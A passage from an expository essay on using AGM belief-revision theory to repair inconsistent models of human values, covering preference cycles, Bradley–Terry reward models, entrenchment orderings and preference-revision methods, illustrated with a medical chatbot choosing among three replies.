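# Principled rules for revising an inconsistent model of human values

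## What it means for a model of human values to be inconsistent

A value model is an AI system's learned representation of what a person or group prefers or values. Systems that act on people's behalf need one because few people could write out their values in enough detail for a machine to follow. But people can say which of two answers is better, and they can state some general principles. A system that learns from such judgements will often learn things that cannot all be true together. For example, someone may rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, or endorse a rule and then decide against it in a hard case. A value model that contains such a set of judgements is inconsistent, and its developers have to decide which of them to give up, if any. Logicians have studied the same question about beliefs since at least 1985, when Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out the AGM theory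 of rational belief change.

### How a system learns values from comparisons

The data are mostly comparisons, each a single judgement that one option is better than another. In language model training, a comparison is a triplet of a prompt, the reply the judge chose, and the reply the judge rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, attribute the format's appeal to convenience, since people often find it far easier to say which of two replies they prefer than to give each one a calibrated score.

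Human labellers compare a language model's outputs, or a second language model does so in their place. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each output a single score. They then adjust the language model until its outputs score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

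Training can also draw on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude draws on it to write training data.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the outlook behind most of this work "preferentist". This outlook treats a person's values as preferences and assumes that a single number for each outcome can represent those preferences. Contradictory judgements cast doubt on that assumption.

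### Three replies in a ring

Suppose a worried patient writes to a medical chatbot about a symptom, and the chatbot drafts three replies. Frank (F) spells out what the symptom could mean, Gentle (G) begins with reassurance, and Short (S) gives the essentials in two lines. One person judges each pair of replies 20 times.

| Pair | Result of 20 judgements |
|---|---|
| Frank against Gentle | Frank 18, Gentle 2 |
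| Gentle against Short | Gentle 12, Short 8 |
| Short against Frank | Short 11, Frank 9 |

A preference graph shows the pattern by drawing each option as a point and each comparison as an arrow from the better option to the worse. Since the person judged each pair many times, each arrow here follows the majority of those judgments. The arrows run from F to G, from G to S, and from S back to F. They form a cycle, which is a chain of strict comparisons that leads back to its starting option. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if every pair has a winner, a set of options with a cycle of any length also contains a cycle of three, so three options are enough to study the problem.

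Three comparisons that form a cycle contradict one another only if we add a rule, transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Given F over G and G over S, transitivity implies F over S, but the person's majority is for S over F. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), the meaning of strict preference rules out preferring F to S and S to F at once. The inconsistent set therefore has four members, the three comparisons and transitivity, and some people defend resolving the inconsistency by dropping transitivity.

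Preferences count as cyclic only when at least one preference in the loop is strict. If the person had said only that F is at least as good as G, G at least as good as S, and S at least as good as F, there would be no inconsistency to repair. The three replies would be equally good, and a reward model could give them the same score.

A sensible person's preferences can form such a ring. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher George Schumm. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. When comparing boxes 1 and 2, the buyer cares only about the red balls and chooses box 1, which has the nicer one. The buyer then chooses box 2 over box 3 based only on the green balls, and box 3 over box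 1 based only on the blue. The buyer has a good reason for each choice. The person judging the replies might likewise compare F with G on candour, G with S on warmth, and S with F on reading time.

The example uses one person because a group can produce a cycle even when each member is consistent. If a third of the labellers rank three replies 1-2-3, a third 2-3-1 and a third 3-1-2, then reply 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by two to one. This is the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways of dividing a population among the rankings of three replies produce a cycle, and they prove that under standard models of how rankings vary, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of replies grows. They assume that every individual has a strict ranking, because they consider a person with cyclic preferences impossible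 to align with. The patient example covers a case where that assumption fails.

### Why scores cannot contain a cycle

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to Zermelo in 1929. It turns comparisons into scores by assuming that the chance of winning depends only on the difference in scores:

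P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of A. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the leader's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

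To match the person's three majority verdicts, a reward model would need r(F) > r(G), r(G) > r(S) and r(S) > r(F), which together imply the impossible r(F) > r(F). A larger network or data set would not change this. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, some set of scores reproduces the majority verdict on every pair if and only if the verdicts contain no cycle. Their result covers every model that assigns each option a single score, whatever formula links scores to choices.

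Matching the frequencies as well as the winners is even harder. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A beating B are exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the odds around any loop of comparisons must multiply to 1, which means their logarithms must sum to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact fit exists if and only if every such sum is zero, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) finds the same obstacle in preferences pooled from many people. For the three replies, the odds are 18 to 2, 12 to 8 and 11 to 9. Their product is 16.5, so no exact fit exists.

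The test can fail even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The order is clearly A, B, C, but under Bradley–Terry the first two rates imply that A beats C about 69% of the time. The model therefore fits these preferences poorly, although they don't contradict each other. Fang and colleagues explain the general difficulty by noting that n options have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n−1 free scores to reproduce them. For 100 replies, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 scores.

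A trained reward model therefore always yields a consistent order, so inspecting its scores will not reveal the contradiction. The contradiction lies earlier, in the comparisons, in the model that judged them or in the stated principles. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that judging models do produce contradictions. They had language models compare four candidate replies pair by pair and found cycles in 5–9% of evaluations, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They attribute the cycles to random error in the judge, but this follows from their noise model, and the rates alone do not establish it.

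Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual training objective amounts to finding the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed frequencies, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. If some set of scores fits the frequencies, training recovers those scores. Otherwise, it returns the nearest scores the formula allows, in the same format and with no warning. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the fitted scores can reverse the ranking that a person would give after deliberation.

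### Reversals, principles and second thoughts

The simplest contradiction that a value model can take in is a direct reversal, in which the same person prefers A to B on one occasion and B to A on another, with nothing relevant changed. Unlike a cycle, a reversal is a contradiction even if preferences aren't assumed to be transitive. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants departed from their own usual answer around 10–18% of the time on average in controversial cases, and 1% of the time or less in the uncontroversial cases in the second of the paper's two studies. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with more than 400 people and found average rates of 6–20%,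 lowest where nearly every feature favoured the same patient. The judge of the three replies is no more consistent than these participants. The minority answers number 2, 8 and 9, and a graph drawn from majorities omits all of them.

A principle can also clash with a judgement about a case. The same judge may hold that reassurance comes first when someone is frightened, and still have chosen Frank over Gentle 18 times. This happens partly because principles are vague and conflict with each other. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), an annotator has to interpret the request, work out which principles bear on it, and decide which takes priority in the case at hand. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives a medical example in which "be helpful" favours telling a user to take an aspirin, "refer to experts" favours telling the user to see a doctor, and the principles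 alone don't determine which advice to give. Either choice ranks one principle above the other, and the next annotator, or the written list, may rank them the other way. Anthropic warns that Claude's constitution may be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases", as thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

Preferences can also conflict with meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing not to care about status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking. The judge in the example may pick Short over Frank because it is quick to read, but wish that reading time did not affect the choice. This kind of conflict is less strict than a cycle, because a person can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. The conflict matters only when a system has to act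 on one of the two preferences.

Some contradictions may be weaker than they look. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, calls values contradictory when firm opinions conflict, as when someone enjoys food and wants to get thin, and underdefined when the person has no strong opinion and the answer depends on how the question is phrased. He sees no clear line between the two. In the patient example, two of the three arrows are close enough to even that they may reflect underdefined values rather than contradictory ones.

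### Why consistency is worth having

The best-known argument for consistency is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of the standard axioms of rational preference, illustrates it with a story set in 1955. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The candidate prefers A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), in both cases for the prestige, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay between those two is large. The dean takes a $20 bribe to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate now has the original offer again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

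The story relies on some assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the agent must be able to combine the options with money, and must always be willing to pay some non-zero sum for the next exchange, whatever has happened before. A candidate with foresight would also see where the trades lead and stop after the first, content with C. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies with a different series of offers, all known in advance. The first is to pay a little and keep A, which ends the dealing. A candidate who refuses may swap A for B, and one who refuses that too may swap A for C. At the last step, the candidate would take C over A. One step earlier, the choice is therefore effectively between B and C, so the candidate would take B. At the outset, then, the choice is between B and A minus a small payment, and the candidate pays, even though refusing every offer would have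 meant keeping A for free. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are unpersuaded that rationality demands global coherence of this sort.

An AI system can cycle through the same options without anyone exploiting it. *TAME* (2026) considers an improvement loop that replaces the current version whenever a new one is better in most categories. Suppose three versions score (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.9) in three categories. The second beats the first in two of the three categories, and in the same way the third beats the second and the first beats the third. If the versions keep being proposed in that order, the loop accepts each one and never stops, while the average score stays at 0.6. A language model that compares two answers at a time can also cycle, since nothing forces its verdicts to be transitive.

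The patient's chatbot has a simpler problem. It has to send one reply, and whichever it sends, the person's majority favours another. The evidence for the three arrows is very uneven. If the person chose at random, Short would still win at least 11 of 20 judgements against Frank about 41% of the time, and Gentle would win at least 12 of 20 against Short about 25% of the time, but Frank would almost never win 18 of 20 against Gentle. Weak evidence alone does not justify removing the arrow from Short to Frank, because the counts do not show which judgements the person would stand by on reflection, and a narrow majority may rest on something the person cares about a good deal. The proposed remedies differ in their results. Some put Gentle second, some put Short second, and one leaves the ring as it is.

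## The AGM theory of belief revision and how it repairs an inconsistent set

Suppose a developer repairs the ring of Frank, Gentle and Short with a script that reads the comparisons in order of arrival and skips any that would complete a cycle. If S over F arrives last, the script drops it and returns the ranking F, G, S. If someone shuffles the file so that F over G comes last, the ranking becomes G, S, F. The chatbot then sends Gentle instead of Frank, although the person has not changed their mind.

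A repair determines which of a person's judgements a system will act on, so it should follow conditions that its designers can state and defend, and a ranking of the judgements that other people can inspect. This is the best argument for AGM theory, in which the conditions are postulates that every acceptable revision must meet, whatever its mechanism. Almeida and Casals (2026) liken the operations to black boxes in their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, because the postulates specify how the operations behave separately from any implementation. Two teams with different software can therefore test it against the same postulates and argue about the ranking instead of the code. According to *Reason maintenance and belief revision*, the postulates also do not require any particular measure of the size of a change, such as the number of beliefs adopted and abandoned.

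None of this rules out the script, which behaves exactly as if each comparison mattered more than all the later ones. But a developer who followed AGM theory would have to write that ranking down, and few people would defend it once they saw it.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

Alchourrón and Makinson studied how legal codes change before they worked with Gärdenfors. Their 1985 paper with him, *On the logic of theory change*, deals with contracting a theory to remove a proposition and revising it to introduce one.

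AGM theory represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X. No real person believes every consequence of their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi answered that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing. For a value model, the sentences would include comparisons such as "F is better than G".

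A belief set can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence p with its consequences and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows. Revision, written K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it. Revision has six basic postulates:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it |
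| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The result contains the new sentence |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing beyond the new sentence and what follows from it together with K |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new sentence conflicts with nothing, the agent adds it and keeps everything |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is consistent | Only a self-contradictory input can make the result inconsistent |
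| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference |

Suppose a value model ranks F over G and G over S, and therefore F over S, and the person then reports S over F. The Success postulate requires the model to accept the new comparison, and Consistency then forbids it to keep both F over G and G over S. If the person had instead reported something that didn't contradict the model, such as that S is better than no reply, Vacuity would have required the model to add that and keep everything else.

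But the postulates do not determine whether to give up F over G or G over S. *AGM-Like Paraconsistent Belief Change* (Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro, 2017) notes that logical form alone cannot settle this, so the agent needs further information about which beliefs matter more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the postulates even allow a revision that, at the first conflict, discards everything except the new sentence and its consequences.

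Some of the postulates are also disputed. Success is the most controversial because it requires the agent to accept even an incredible input, and a variant called semi-revision drops that requirement. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* presents a counterexample to one half of Vacuity, the requirement to keep every old belief when the new information is compatible with all of them. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. On learning that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, this person gives up the beliefs about Verdi and Bizet, since either could be wrong, and keeps the one about Satie. The person then learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with the remaining beliefs, since Verdi might be French, so Vacuity requires the person to keep believing that Satie is French. Yet dropping that belief seems reasonable, because all three composers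 now appear to share a country, and that country could be Italy.

Lin treats this example as the start of an argument, since defenders may find ways to explain it away. He also observes that most of the literature takes the postulates to describe a perfectly rational agent. An agent that has already broken a postulate may do better to undo the mistake than to obey the postulate now. This caveat applies to value models in particular, because they pick up their contradictions in training, without having followed any postulate.

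### Remainders and selection functions

To remove p from K without needless loss, the agent can begin by finding the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. These are the remainders, and K⊥p is the set of all of them. A remainder is as large as it can be, in the sense that putting back any other member of K would bring p back too. A selection function γ then picks the best remainder or remainders, and the agent keeps whatever the chosen ones have in common:

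K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K⊥p)

This is partial meet contraction, the main innovation of the 1985 paper. It has two extreme forms, and a usable contraction has to lie somewhere between them. In maxichoice contraction, γ always picks a single remainder, so the agent keeps as much as possible. If K is a closed belief set and the agent uses this contraction to revise by a sentence that contradicts K, the result contains either q or its negation for every sentence q in the language. A single comparison that contradicted a value model would therefore leave it with a verdict on every question. In full meet contraction, γ picks all the remainders, and the agent keeps only what they all share. Using it to revise by a sentence that contradicts K leaves only that sentence and its consequences.

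Revision then takes two steps. The agent first contracts by the negation of the new sentence, which makes room for it, and then expands by the sentence itself. This is the Levi identity:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

By a representation theorem, an operation satisfies the six postulates in the table if and only if it is a revision built from a partial meet contraction in this way. Accepting the postulates therefore means accepting the procedure, with only the choice of γ left open. Contraction has a matching theorem with six postulates of its own. Five closely resemble those for revision, and the sixth, Recovery, has caused more argument than all the others.

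### Entrenchment

The basic postulates still allow a selection function to be erratic, favouring one kind of sentence when the agent gives up p and a quite different kind when the agent gives up q. To prevent this, Gärdenfors ranked sentences by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. Laws of nature, for instance, explain more than single facts do, so an agent should generally give up the single facts first.

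Write p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q", and p < q for "p is less entrenched than q". Gärdenfors proposed five postulates for the ranking:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | If r ranks at least as high as q, and q as high as p, then r ranks at least as high as p |
| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | A sentence never outranks what follows from it |
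| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p and q), or q ≤ (p and q) | A conjunction ranks at least as high as its weaker part |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p ∉ K if and only if p ≤ q for every q | The sentences at the bottom are exactly those the agent does not believe |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths rank at the top |

Dominance holds because an agent who gives up q must also give up any p that implies it. Conjunctiveness holds because giving up "p and q" means giving up at least one of the two, so the agent can give up the less entrenched one.

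The first three postulates together imply that the agent can compare any two sentences. By Conjunctiveness, at least one of p and q ranks no higher than "p and q". By Dominance, "p and q" ranks no higher than either of its parts. Transitivity then gives p ≤ q or q ≤ p. This is a strong demand on someone whose comparisons run in a circle, because they must rank those comparisons without creating another circle. Almeida and Casals report the objection that such orderings can misrepresent importance that depends on context.

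Given a ranking, the rule for contraction is that q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < (p or q), or p is a logical truth. For example, a scholar who believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should keep the belief about Shakespeare if she gives up the one about the car. The rule allows this because she holds "the car is outside or Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*" more firmly than the claim about the car alone. A simpler rule, which Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied under the name of severe withdrawal, would keep q whenever q outranks p. This has the awkward consequence that, if the belief about Shakespeare is the more entrenched, the scholar can give up the belief about the car alone but cannot give up the one about Shakespeare without losing both.

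A second representation theorem shows that contraction by entrenchment is equivalent to partial meet contraction in which γ picks the best remainders according to a transitive relation. These are also the only contractions that satisfy the six basic postulates and two more about giving up conjunctions. The first requires that whatever survives giving up p, and also survives giving up q, survives giving up "p and q". The second requires that if giving up "p and q" removes p, it also removes everything that giving up p would remove. A developer who accepts all eight postulates is therefore committed to some entrenchment ordering, and it makes sense to ask which one.

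### Why a closed set cannot hold a useful contradiction

So far K has been consistent, with any contradiction coming from new information. The value model of the three replies is already inconsistent. An inconsistent belief set is useless, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. Suppose a model contains both "F is better than S" and its negation. The first sentence implies that either F is better than S or an insult is better than all three replies. The negation rules out the first option, so an insult is better than all three replies. Any other conclusion follows by the same two steps.

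There is therefore only one inconsistent belief set, and it contains every sentence in the language. Two people with entirely different cycles in their preferences would have the same closed value model, and nothing in it would show what either had said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all distinctions have been lost, and no later operation can restore them.

One way to handle an inconsistent belief set is to change the logic. In a paraconsistent logic a contradiction does not imply everything, so many different inconsistent belief sets can exist. Testa and colleagues define a repair operation for such sets, and they argue that real agents do accept contradictory statements without believing everything. For some years nobody could rank beliefs by entrenchment in most of the logics they favour, because those logics do not allow logically equivalent sentences to replace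 one another in every context. Coniglio, Figallo and Testa (2024), in *Paraconsistent Belief Revision*, construct a logic that does allow this, so entrenchment can be defined in it. A developer who uses this approach must still be willing to reason about values in a non-classical logic.

A neural network poses a different difficulty because it does not store its values as sentences. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, tested whether language models keep the same stance when prompts ask them to argue opposite sides of a public controversy, and found that many do not. They suggest that a training method inspired by AGM theory could in principle form a consistent set of beliefs while a model learns from text. Disagreement in the text could inform the entrenchment ordering, so that the model would hold "vaccines are good for society" strongly and "technology is an inherent good" weakly.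 But they add that no such method can yet work directly, because researchers lack operators that measure contradiction or consequence in a network's internal representations. Developers can still repair the recorded comparisons and the written principles before training, because those are explicit.

### Belief bases, kernels and consolidation

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson keeps classical logic but does not require the set of beliefs to be closed under logical consequence. A belief base A contains only the sentences that the agent holds independently of other beliefs. The agent holds all other beliefs only because they follow from the base. Inconsistent bases can differ from one another, so a base with a contradiction in it still contains what the person said.

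Bases also record how a person came to hold a view. Suppose one judge has found Frank better than Gentle and Gentle better than Short. A second judge has found the same, and has also compared Frank with Short directly and found Frank better. Both judges' bases have the same consequences, including that Frank is better than Short. If each judge then gives up the view that Gentle is better than Short, the first also loses the view that Frank is better than Short, because nothing else supported it, but the second keeps it. The judges' belief sets were identical before the change, so if we represented their views as belief sets, only a difference in their selection functions could account for the different results.

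Kernel contraction is one way to contract a belief base A by a sentence p. A p-kernel is a subset of A that implies p and has no proper subset that does. An incision function selects at least one sentence from every p-kernel, and the agent removes exactly the selected sentences. Consolidation uses kernel or partial meet contraction to contract A by an arbitrary contradiction, written "falsum", which gives the consolidated base A! = A ÷ falsum. The kernels are then the minimal inconsistent subsets of A, and the repair must remove at least one sentence from each.

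If we assume transitivity and asymmetry, each kernel in a base of strict comparisons consists of the arrows of one cycle in the preference graph that visits no option twice. Finding and ranking the kernels can be slow, since the number of such cycles can grow exponentially with the number of options. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision in general is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in the worst case. Large data sets may therefore need approximations, which may not satisfy the postulates.

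### Recovery

Recovery is the postulate that removing a sentence and then adding it back restores every belief in the original set: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. It was meant to limit how much a contraction removes, and some examples support it. A person who loses and then regains the belief that there is a dollar in their pocket seems to end up with the same beliefs as before.

Other examples count against the recovery postulate. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child at all. Later a reliable source confirms that she did have a child. Recovery implies that the reader should now believe again in both the son and the daughter, even though only the novel said she had both.

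Closed belief sets produce this result because any set K that contains q also contains "if p, then q", which follows from q. This conditional never helps to derive p, so every remainder keeps it, and adding p back then restores q. A belief base contains the conditional only if the agent holds it independently, so Recovery can fail. Suppose the judge's base is {F over G, G over S}, and the judge no longer wants to be committed to F over S. The judge must drop one of the two comparisons, say G over S. If the judge later finds a separate reason to put Frank above Short, the base becomes {F over G, F over S}, and G over S is not restored. This is better behaviour for a model of someone's values, because the new reason had nothing to do with Gentle.

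Bases still need a rule against removing beliefs unnecessarily, and Hansson's Relevance postulate provides one. If the agent removes q when giving up p, there must be some set between the contracted base and the original that does not imply p but would if q were added. This means that q must have helped to imply p. Testa and colleagues note that Relevance and Recovery are equivalent for closed sets when the other postulates hold, although Relevance seems much more intuitive. The unwelcome results therefore come from applying a sensible condition to sets that contain too much. Researchers have also looked for weaker conditions that would avoid Recovery on closed sets, but according to Almeida and Casals none has won wide acceptance.

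### Consolidating the three replies

The base for the patient example consists of the three majority comparisons: F over G, G over S and S over F. Asymmetry is the rule that if S is better than F, F is not better than S. The AGM framework lets us hold asymmetry and transitivity fixed by building them into the consequence operation Cn. They then have the same status as logical truths, so no contraction can remove them.

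The three comparisons clash under these rules, but any two of them are consistent with each other, so there is a single kernel, which contains all three. There are three remainders:

| Comparison given up | Comparisons kept | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| S over F | F over G, G over S | F, G, S |
| F over G | G over S, S over F | G, S, F |
| G over S | S over F, F over G | S, F, G |

The entrenchment ordering determines which of the remainders to keep. Suppose the person holds S over F most firmly, because a frightened reader may not get through a long message, and G over S least firmly. The best remainder then gives up only G over S, which leaves the order S, F, G, and the chatbot sends Short. A developer who ranked the comparisons by the size of their majorities would give up S over F instead and send Frank. Both repairs satisfy the theory. Almeida and Casals count the lack of a method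 for ranking among the gaps between theory and practice, since AGM theory requires a ranking but offers little guidance on how to get one from users or data.

If all three comparisons are equally entrenched, no remainder is better than the others, and the agent keeps only the comparisons that all the remainders share. They share none, so the chatbot loses all three, even F over G, which the person affirmed 18 times out of 20. If instead F over G ranks highest and the other two tie, only F over G survives, and the model has no view about Short. In a larger graph where every comparison is equally entrenched, the survivors are exactly the comparisons that lie on no cycle. Dropping the rest is reasonable when there is no reason to choose among them, but a system that must send a reply cannot always leave the choice open.

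When the ranking does single out one comparison to give up, the repair reverses that comparison as well as removing it. Giving up G over S leaves S over F and F over G, which together imply S over G by transitivity. The repaired model therefore ranks Short above Gentle, although the person preferred Gentle to Short in 12 of 20 judgements.

The base also leaves out how often the person made each judgement. A set either contains a sentence or does not, so 18 judgements for F over G count the same as one. If the base also included the minority answers, it would contain every comparison in both directions, and its remainders would be all six rankings of the three replies. Frequencies can affect the result only through the entrenchment ordering or through an earlier decision, like the one here, to record only majority answers.

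The base can also contain principles. Let P be the judge's principle that reassurance comes first when someone is frightened, which in this case implies G over F. The base now has two kernels, {P, F over G} and the original ring. Removing F over G breaks both and leaves the order G, S, F. If F over G is more entrenched than anything else, P must be removed, along with one of the other two comparisons.

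This larger base also shows how kernel contraction can remove more than necessary. An incision function might select F over G from the first kernel and G over S from the second, which would leave only P and S over F. Once F over G is gone, though, G over S can safely stay, so removing it violates Relevance. Partial meet contraction cannot produce this result, because every remainder that contains P and S over F also contains G over S.

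All these results depend on building transitivity into the logic. A developer could instead place it in the base as a sentence T and hold only asymmetry fixed. The original ring then has one kernel with four members, T and the three comparisons, and a fourth remainder gives up T and keeps the ring intact. Because T is a general rule, giving it up would also remove transitivity for every other set of options. The developer could limit this loss by splitting T into separate instances for particular options, but keeping the ring would still mean removing three of them, the ones that derive F over S, G over F and S over G.

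Coniglio and colleagues describe a level of protection between these two treatments. In one of the paraconsistent systems they build on, an agent can mark a belief as consistent, and no contraction can remove that belief until the agent removes the mark. Marking transitivity this way would protect it from ordinary repairs but still let the agent deliberately drop it. People who defend keeping cycles would remove the mark and rank T below all three comparisons.

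## AGM revision applied to preference orders

Consolidation starts with data that already contain a preference cycle. Often, though, a system has a consistent ranking and then someone corrects it. For example, the chatbot ranks reply F above G and G above S, but the user reports preferring S to F. The AGM postulates do not determine which older comparison the system must then drop.

The AGM postulates apply to sentences about anything, and logicians have since adapted them to preference orders. In the most developed version, a ranking of the comparisons determines which ones the system gives up, and the method is concrete enough for a developer to run.

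### Hansson's four operations

Sven Ove Hansson set out a framework for changing preferences in 1995. Alechina, Liu and Logan list its four operations in *Efficient minimal preference change*. Two are revision and contraction, applied here to sentences such as "S is better than F". The other two are addition, which introduces a new option, and subtraction, which removes one.

AGM theory has no counterpart to adding or removing options, but both operations matter for a value model. Removing an option is the quickest way to break a preference cycle. If the clinic forbids two-line answers, Short is no longer an option and only the preference for F over G remains, so the contradiction is gone. Adding an option can disrupt older preferences. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a diner who prefers fish to soup until she discovers turmeric, after which she prefers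 soup with turmeric to any fish.

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, explains Hansson's formal model. A preference relation is a set of ordered pairs, such as (F, G) and (G, S), and the sentence "F is better than G" is true of a relation that contains the pair (F, G). Sentences can also contain "not", "and" and "or". Every sentence is either true or false of a single relation, so one relation cannot represent a person who has no view. Hansson therefore represents a person by a set of relations, and the person holds only the sentences that are true of all of them. Someone undecided between F and G is represented by a set in which one relation ranks F above G and another ranks G above F. Transitivity and the other rules for "better" belong to the consequence operation, as they did in the consolidation of the three replies.

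Hansson also had to change how the operations are related. He defines contraction in terms of revision, whereas the Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction. His reasoning is that giving up a preference means opening oneself to the possibility that it is false.

The input also needs more information. After the correction "S is better than F", counting changed preferences rules out the order S, G, F, which gives up both F over G and G over S, but it leaves S, F, G and G, S, F tied. Hansson's revision therefore takes a set of options along with the new preference, and whoever chooses the set in effect chooses which old comparison to give up. The revision gives priority to preserving the preferences among options outside the set. If the set contains only S, F stays above G and the result is S, F, G. If it contains only F, G stays above S and the result is G, S, F.

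The reason for a new preference can guide that choice. In Grüne-Yanoff's example, a diner ranks Afghan food above Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi above Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, the change may be a reason to put Chinese above Bangladeshi as well. Grüne-Yanoff takes this to favour the order Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan, which Hansson's method rejects. But the order Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi also puts Chinese above both, and it keeps Afghan above Bangladeshi. The example seems to show only that similarity between options can break the tie. Likewise, if the user prefers Short to Frank because it is quick to read, and Gentle is as long as Frank, then G over S is the comparison to drop.

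Hansson's model leaves out the beliefs behind such reasons and, as Cadilhac and colleagues point out, does not represent how beliefs and preferences interact. For example, it cannot represent a user who likes Short only because they think frightened people stop reading, and who would change their mind if they learned otherwise.

### Adding comparisons back level by level

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, rank the comparisons themselves, following a suggestion by the economist Amartya Sen that people can have preferences over their preferences. Their method starts from a prior order π, which ranks its options from best to worst with no ties or gaps. The new preference o can leave options unranked but must contain no cycle. The method treats o as authoritative and keeps every comparison in it.

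Suppose the prior order is F, G, S, N, where N means sending no reply, and the user reports preferring S to F.

1. List the direct comparisons of the prior, which are those between neighbours: F over G, G over S and S over N. All others, such as F over N, follow by transitivity. Haret and Wallner assume that the direct comparisons are the ones the person actually stated.
2. Combine the prior with the new preference and find the cycles. S over F closes a ring with F over G and G over S. The comparisons that lie on no cycle form the cycle-free part, which here contains F over N, G over N and S over N.
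3. Start the new order with o and the cycle-free part.
4. Take the direct comparisons that do lie on a cycle and add them back in order of rank, most important level first. If adding a whole level would create a cycle, skip that level and go on to the next.

Suppose F over G ranks highest, and G over S and S over N tie below it. The method first adds F over G, which gives S, F, G, N. At the next level, S over N is already in place, so the method tries only G over S. Adding it would create a cycle, so the method skips it and the order stays S, F, G, N.

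In symbols, let X⁺ be X together with everything that follows from it by transitivity, let α be the cycle-free part, and let Lᵢ be the direct comparisons on level i that lie on a cycle. Then:

add⁰ = (o ∪ α)⁺

addⁱ = (addⁱ⁻¹ ∪ Lᵢ)⁺ if this contains no cycle, and addⁱ⁻¹ otherwise

The revised order, π ▷ o, is what remains after the last level.

### Frank, Gentle and Short under two rankings

The method needs a ranking of comparisons, and Haret and Wallner offer two simple ones as a proof of concept. The trivial ranking treats all direct comparisons as equally important. The lexicographic ranking orders them as they occur in the prior, so the comparison between the best two options comes first.

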